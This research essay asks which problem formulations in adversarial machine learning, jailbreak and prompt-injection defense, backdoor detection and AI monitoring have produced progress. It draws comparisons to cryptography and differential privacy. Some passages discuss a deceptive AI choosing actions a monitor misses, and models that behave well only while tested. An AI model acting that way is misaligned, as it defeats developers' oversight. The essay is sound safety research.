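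Defenders of partial safeguards reply that these safeguards give developers more time, make attacks harder and produce evidence. Testers need a growing number of hours to break some models, which shows that the first two are possible against people. For an AI system that is trying to deceive its developers, part of the difficulty is the risk of getting caught. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of noticing each harmful action, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one in a plan that needs 30. The developer can then study what happened, change the training or stop using the system.

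This calculation also assumes that the monitor's chance of catching each action is independent of the others. A system that understands the monitor might choose 30 actions that the monitor never detects. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly capability grows. People can learn from failures if AI systems go through a long period in which they sometimes try to get past safeguards and fail, but early results will be little guide to what comes next if the systems go quickly from posing no threat to defeating every safeguard.

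Howe and colleagues' results leave open whether greater capability favours attackers or defenders. At every model size they studied, attackers gained if both sides doubled their computing power. But larger models were harder to attack after adversarial training, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computing power than defending. That prediction is a long extrapolation, because they only tested models with up to about 12 billion parameters.

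Yudkowsky's objection also applies to some partial wins more than others. A filter's record depends on how clever its attackers were. A certificate, however, holds against any attacker who stays within the radius, and a switched-off sending tool stays off no matter how persuasive an email is. These two defenses come closer to his standard of a short argument with few assumptions. A very capable attacker would still look for ways around those assumptions, such as making larger changes or exploiting a bug in the software that controls the tool.

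### Today's failures as stand-ins for later ones

Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small perturbations as a toy version of a harder problem, one on which researchers could easily measure progress, and hoped that a solution would generalise. Keeping perturbations within a small radius made scoring easy, because researchers could assume that any image close to a labelled one had the same label. But the best methods trained directly on the score, and Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the results didn't seem to generalise to other threat models. Later measurements are somewhat more encouraging, because they show that robustness does carry over to similar attacks.

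Some alignment researchers now suggest a different kind of stand-in, a problem that already occurs naturally in AI systems and has the same cause as one they expect later. Adversarial examples are a candidate. They exist because a network has learned something that matches what its developers intended on ordinary inputs but differs on others. A system that had learned an approximation of human values could have the same flaw. If it searched through enough plans for the one it rated highest, it might well pick one for which the approximation is wrong.

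Adversarial examples have an advantage as a stand-in for the real problem over models like Anthropic's sleeper agents, which researchers deliberately trained to behave badly. Nobody trained models to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, so there is less doubt about whether ordinary training can produce this failure.

On this view, researchers learn little about alignment from some useful security work. A filter in front of a language model may stop criminals from misusing the model, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. Researchers would learn much more from training an image classifier to agree with people on every picture, including those designed to fool it, even if criminals have no interest in image classifiers.

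Researchers can use a similar stand-in for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. They can study whether a current model's explanation of an answer reflects the computation that produced it. Checking that the model's answers are consistent isn't enough, because a model that always reported what people believe would also give consistent answers.

An easier problem can fail as a stand-in for the real one if the two have different causes. Image networks mostly learn from still pictures, while people see a moving world. If training on video made classifiers see as people do, we might still know no more about how a system learns values.

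Results can also fail to carry over if the solution relies on something the later problem lacks. People can say at a glance whether a picture shows a cat, so researchers can label as many altered pictures as they can afford. Nobody can judge a complicated plan for a company or a country that quickly, and two careful people may disagree about it. Later systems may also have abilities that a classifier doesn't, such as recognising a test and behaving well only while it lasts.

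Failure on an easier problem is usually more informative than success. If researchers can't make a classifier robust when people know all the right answers, they have reason to doubt that the same methods will work when people don't. This inference is weaker for systems that don't search intensely for highly rated plans, because that search creates the danger. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the better ordinary plans, so it would be much less likely to choose one that the classifier wrongly rates highly.

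Researchers can partly check a stand-in before relying on it by testing whether a method that works on the stand-in also works on a third problem that supposedly has the same cause. Li and colleagues' comparison is such a check. It found that methods that worked on small perturbations also worked under other norms but not on warped images. Nobody can run the final check, on an AI system much more capable than its developers, until such a system exists.

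## Which properties of a formulation predict progress?

A researcher has to choose a problem years before anyone knows whether its results will carry over to a harder one. Two position papers from February 2025 give advice on how to choose, based on what went wrong with image classifiers.

### Two diagnoses

Rando and colleagues argue that the move from image classifiers to language models made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They list seven difficulties. Researchers struggle to define what counts as a successful attack, what the attacker may do, and where one piece of training data ends and another begins, and they have no good way to search for the worst attack and no principle to base a defence on. Researchers also can't easily measure harm or usefulness, and they can't reproduce results on commercial models that change without notice.

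Rando and colleagues checked six research areas for these seven difficulties. Backdoors and other tampering with training data have all seven, and jailbreaks and prompt injection have six each. Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data, has three.

Machine unlearning shows how much the formulation of a problem can matter. It originally meant removing the influence of one training example, as if the model had never been trained on it. This problem has exact solutions. For example, a developer can split the training data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' predictions by majority vote. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, which takes about a twentieth of the compute needed to retrain them all. With language models, unlearning has come to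 mean removing a whole subject, such as bioweapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can list every training example that contributes to a subject, and an attacker may be able to retrain the model. This version has six of the seven difficulties.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues put more of the blame on researchers' goals. They say people working on image classifiers pursued higher scores without rigorous, standardised tests, and so produced defences that only seemed to work. They recommend splitting the problem of keeping language models aligned under attack into smaller problems, and choosing objectives that make results measurable, reproducible and comparable.

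Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined sub-problems, but only for research that aims at scientific understanding. Showing that a real product is vulnerable can be useful even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly. They ask researchers to state which aim a paper has.

Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views, one of which is that the problems only look harder because the field has moved from toy versions to real security. Researchers could still define a toy problem for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix, but most have preferred to study attackers without such limits. Rando and colleagues largely accept this description but disagree about whether research on the full problem can show measurable progress.

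Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because bomb instructions are unacceptable in any context, whereas an image classifier must still answer "guacamole" when shown real guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They also compare methods that look for warning signs inside a language model to detectors for adversarial images, which later attacks defeated. Anthropic's linear probe, one such method, has held up fairly well since, but it covers a narrow subject and works together with a second classifier.

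Some developers hope that several layers of safeguards, with some details kept secret, will be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but object that outsiders can't test such systems rigorously. Others point out that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues doubt that this amounts to worst-case security, but the point has become stronger since 2025, because breaking some models now takes testers hours when it would once have taken minutes.

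No full retrospective has tested either paper's advice. Rando and colleagues' paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The 2026 conference version has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, but the argument has barely changed, and the abstract still says only that another decade of work "may be failing". Other researchers have worked on the measurement problem. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) provides common tools for robustness experiments, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language models used as judges don't measure robustness reliably.

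### Is a clear definition enough?

Robustness to small image changes has almost every property these papers recommend. Its definition fits on one line, anyone can download the test images, and a public leaderboard tests every model with the same attacks. But after more than a decade, the best CIFAR-10 classifier still fails on about a quarter of the images under these attacks.

A clear definition can also be wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to their training runs, and it predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. People would also score about 90%, because some of the permitted changes make the original label wrong. Even a model with human-level robustness would therefore seem to fall short.

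The definition also leaves out the accuracy that robust models lose on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Only two of the robust models were more accurate on such images, each by about 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, the robust models were on average 29 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under attack gives developers little reason to reduce this loss.

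A short definition can also require an enormous amount. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They found such images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. To estimate how many independent directions the images vary in, they calculated

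(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance in one direction and D is the number of colour values. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the result is 3. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, it is about 10. For the images that an ordinary network confidently calls cats, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

The set of images that the network classifies as cats therefore extends in almost every direction, and includes images that look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues argue that, as a result, some of these images are very close to any photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, those whose classes had fewer dimensions tended to be more robust, as this explanation predicts, although a correlation doesn't establish causation. Even in the most robust networks, the classes had far more dimensions than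 real photographs do. To fully meet the definition, a network would have to correctly classify a vast number of images that nobody has labelled.

### Eight candidate properties

If clarity isn't enough, other properties of a formulation may do better at predicting progress. The earlier cases suggest eight:

- Bounded attacks: a rule limits what the attacker can submit or change.
- Lasting guarantee: success means a proof, or a restriction in ordinary code, that later attacks can't undo.
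- Abstention: the system may decline to answer or flag the input.
- Price: each attempt costs the attacker money, time or the risk of losing an account.
- Tolerance: the goal allows a stated amount of failure.
- Recovery: people can repair the harm after a failure.
- Checking: someone can tell cheaply and reliably whether a defence worked. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting AI agents work on failures with an objective benchmark, since errors can slip past a fallible human judge.
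- Avoidance: researchers can succeed without also solving adversarial examples, as Carlini advised.

In the table, ✓ means a formulation has the property, ~ means it has the property in part, and a blank means it lacks the property or doesn't specify it. The formulations in the first seven rows produced guarantees, the next six produced limited results, and the last four produced little or nothing.

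| Formulation | Bounded attacks | Lasting guarantee | Abstention | Price | Tolerance | Recovery | Checking | Avoidance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for small image changes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ~ | | ✓ | | Held, for tiny changes |
| Abstaining after seeing a whole batch | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | Proved, for simple rules |
| Correcting a backdoored function | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | Proved, for simple functions |
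| Flagging a random backdoor trigger | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | Proved, for learnable functions |
| Fixing an agent's actions in advance | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | Held, with fewer tasks completed |
| Learning from mistakes people notice | | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Proved, for simple learners |
| Quantilizing | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | Proved limit on expected harm |
| Small image changes, tested by attack | ✓ | | | | ~ | | ✓ | | Most defences broken, adversarial training held |
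| Blocking universal jailbreaks about weapons | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ~ | | Attacks cost more, some versions broken |
| Repairing a filter after each jailbreak | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ~ | ~ | Worked on fixed attacks |
| Removing dangerous training data | | | | ✓ | ~ | | ~ | ✓ | Slowed retraining, failed if the attacker supplied the facts |
| Training away failures that benchmarks measure | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ~ | Large average gains |
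| Rejecting every description of an injury | | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | Attack time doubled, goal missed |
| Detecting altered images, tested by attack | ✓ | | ✓ | | ~ | | ✓ | | Ten early detectors bypassed |
| Stopping all jailbreaks and prompt injections | | | ✓ | | ~ | | ~ | | 12 recent defences bypassed |
| Finding any backdoor by inspection | | | | | | | ~ | | Proved impossible for some models |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | | ✓ | | | | | | | Still open |

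Avoidance separates the groups best. Six of the seven formulations that produced guarantees have it, and none of the last four do. The exception is certificates, because proving that a classifier resists every small change is at least as hard as making it resist them. A researcher who followed Carlini's advice strictly would not have worked on them. Randomized smoothing worked anyway, because the network only has to do well on average under random noise, and a theorem turns that average performance into a guarantee against small changes chosen by an attacker.

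The other six formulations are similar. For example, a defender who corrects a backdoored function queries the suspect model only on random inputs. An email that completely fools an agent still can't add an action to a plan that software has already fixed. The limit on a quantilizer's expected harm holds even if its ranking is badly wrong about some plans. In all seven formulations with guarantees, no trained model has to be right on an input that someone chose to fool it. A better version of Carlini's advice may therefore be to choose problems with this property.

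Tolerance of failure also separates the groups fairly well. Five of the first seven formulations allow a stated amount of failure, and none of the last four fully do. Two problems studied by the Alignment Research Center allow a closer comparison. Its researchers found no solution to eliciting latent knowledge, where one plausible counterexample defeats a strategy. They proved several theorems about the backdoor game, where the trigger is random and the defender may sometimes lose. The two problems differ in other ways too, so tolerance may not fully explain the difference in progress.

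The guarantee column is less informative than it looks, because the formulations in the first seven rows were selected for having produced guarantees. Eliciting latent knowledge also requires a guarantee, and nobody has found one.

Abstention hardly separates the groups, since about half the formulations in each allow it. This fits Tramèr's theorem that a robust detector implies a robust classifier at half the radius. Abstention seems to help when combined with something else, such as access to the whole batch or software that controls what an agent can do.

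Whether a formulation bounds attacks is also a weak predictor of progress. Researchers made little progress against image changes limited to a strict radius, but found guarantees for agents that may read any text. Easy checking appears in most of the successes and makes failures easier to expose, but image defences had it for a decade and most of them still broke. Penalising attempts appears only among the limited results, where it delayed attackers. Too few formulations mention recovery to say much about it, though a fatal first mistake leaves no chance to learn.

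### Encryption

Cryptography offers a test on a field outside machine learning. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy, in which an intercepted message tells the eavesdropper nothing:

Pr[message | intercepted text] = Pr[message]

One cipher achieves perfect secrecy by combining the message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. Shannon proved that no cipher can do this with a much shorter key, because perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as messages. To send a gigabyte of data, two people would first have to exchange a gigabyte of key in secret.

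In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser, who later worked on undetectable backdoors, and Silvio Micali gave a weaker definition that considers only attackers with realistic computing power. One equivalent form is a game:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
2. The sender flips a coin to decide which one to encrypt.
3. The attacker sees the result and guesses which message it was.

The cipher is secure if every efficient attacker satisfies

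Pr[correct guess] ≤ 1/2 + ε(n)

where n is the length of the key and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. The attacker may therefore do slightly better than a coin flip, but not by enough to matter.

Under this definition, a short key can protect a very large file. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker trying a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The proofs are conditional, and typically show that anyone who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, or break a simpler component such as AES. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, but people trust it because decades of attacks have failed.

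Encryption has a lasting guarantee, as long as its underlying assumption holds, and it tolerates a tiny rate of failure. It doesn't allow recovery, because nobody can take back a secret once someone has read it. It meets the revised version of Carlini's condition because it doesn't rely on a trained model.

In the slides of a talk, Carlini (2021) described his field, adversarial machine learning, as "crypto pre-Shannon" and contrasted its standards with those of cryptography, crediting the comparison to David Evans. Cryptographers aim to limit an attacker's chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸, and consider a cipher broken if it reaches 2⁻¹²⁷. Machine learning researchers aim to limit it to about one half, and consider a defence broken when attacks always succeed.

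A better definition might not be enough to catch up with cryptography, though. The person receiving an encrypted message has a key that the attacker lacks, but a white-box attacker has full access to the image classifier. Cryptographers can also state exactly what decryption should return, while nobody has written down exactly which images show cats.

### Data privacy

Organisations that publish data about people used to rely on removing names to protect privacy. In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney identified the Massachusetts governor's hospital records in data without names by matching date of birth, sex and postcode with a voter list.

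One response was k-anonymity, which requires at least k people in the published data to share each combination of such details. Anyone can check this by counting rows. But if k is 5 and all five people in a group have cancer, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the group learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Other researchers added a rule that each group must contain a variety of diagnoses, and others found weaknesses in that rule. Each version relied on assumptions about what the attacker knew or wanted to learn. K-anonymity was precisely defined and easy to check, but it failed in much the same way as the early image defences.

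In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated answers "yes" three-quarters of the time, and someone who hasn't does so a quarter of the time. Either answer is at most 3 times as likely from one as from the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves whether someone cheated,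 but the survey can still estimate how many people did. If 40% of a large group answer "yes", the true share is about 30%, because 0.25 + 0.3/2 = 0.4.

The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows and however cleverly they analyse the answers. The losses add up, so an organisation that answers ten queries with ε = 0.1 each has a total ε of at most 1. It can set a limit on total ε and stop answering when it reaches that limit. The formulation therefore gives a lasting guarantee, tolerates some privacy loss and bounds the loss from each query.

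Differential privacy is also weaker than an older goal, which was that published data should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. Dwork proved that useful data can't meet this standard. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, it reveals something about every smoker, including those who took no part. Differential privacy guarantees only that taking part makes little difference to what the results reveal.

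Mistakes in publishing statistics about private data are hard to undo or detect, because nobody can take back published data or see from a table of statistics how much privacy its subjects have lost. Encryption is also hard to check, since an observer can't tell from a scrambled message whether the cipher is secure. When there is a proof, people can check the proof instead of the output, so being able to check outputs easily probably matters most where no proof exists.

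Differential privacy depends on knowing which data belong to one person, which is harder with language models. Rando and colleagues point out that a model could learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia articles without training on the book. In that case, limiting the influence of one document does little to limit what the model learns.

### Other explanations

Most of the successful formulations required less than the original problem, which may explain their success, but requiring less doesn't reliably help. Whether they kept enough of the original problem is a separate question. A detector only has to flag altered images, yet attackers bypassed ten detectors. Removing names from data requires less of an organisation than differential privacy does, but gives much weaker protection. A certificate is less demanding in that it covers a smaller radius, but more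 demanding in that it requires a proof. Progress seems to depend on which requirement researchers drop. The requirement that a trained model be right on hostile inputs is particularly hard to meet.

Money and effort may also explain progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies attributes the recent gains mainly to targeted investment by AI companies. In a competition his team ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. On one model, his team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, which the company had invested in protecting against, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

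This is good evidence that effort matters within one formulation, but it explains the differences between formulations much less well. Researchers wrote thousands of papers on adversarial examples and got limited results, while three people proved the main theorem about randomized smoothing. The comparison between five hours and ten minutes is also confounded. Biological misuse is a narrow subject that few ordinary users ask about, so the companies may have invested where the problem was also easier.

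Davies reports much less progress in protecting models with downloadable weights, which attackers can change directly. This may be partly because developers have invested less in defending them, but the formulation is also harder. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker who can change both the input and the model is strictly more powerful than one who can change only the input.

Hindsight is the most serious problem. Anyone who fills in such a table today already knows the outcomes, and several of the marks could reasonably be different. Carlini's condition was revised after a case didn't fit the original, so the new version was bound to fit the cases in the table. Encryption and differential privacy do little to remove this doubt, because people remember them for their success, and there may be forgotten formulations with the same properties that led nowhere.

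A fairer test would score a formulation before many people have worked on it. One candidate is the toy problem of jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. The attacks are bounded, and checking is easy if the forbidden output is one exact sentence, but a trained model would still have to behave correctly on inputs chosen to fool it. If that requirement is the decisive property, the results should resemble those for small image changes, with many broken defences and perhaps one that remains partly effective. If researchers instead solve the problem quickly, clear definitions and easy checking deserve more weight than the record so far justifies.
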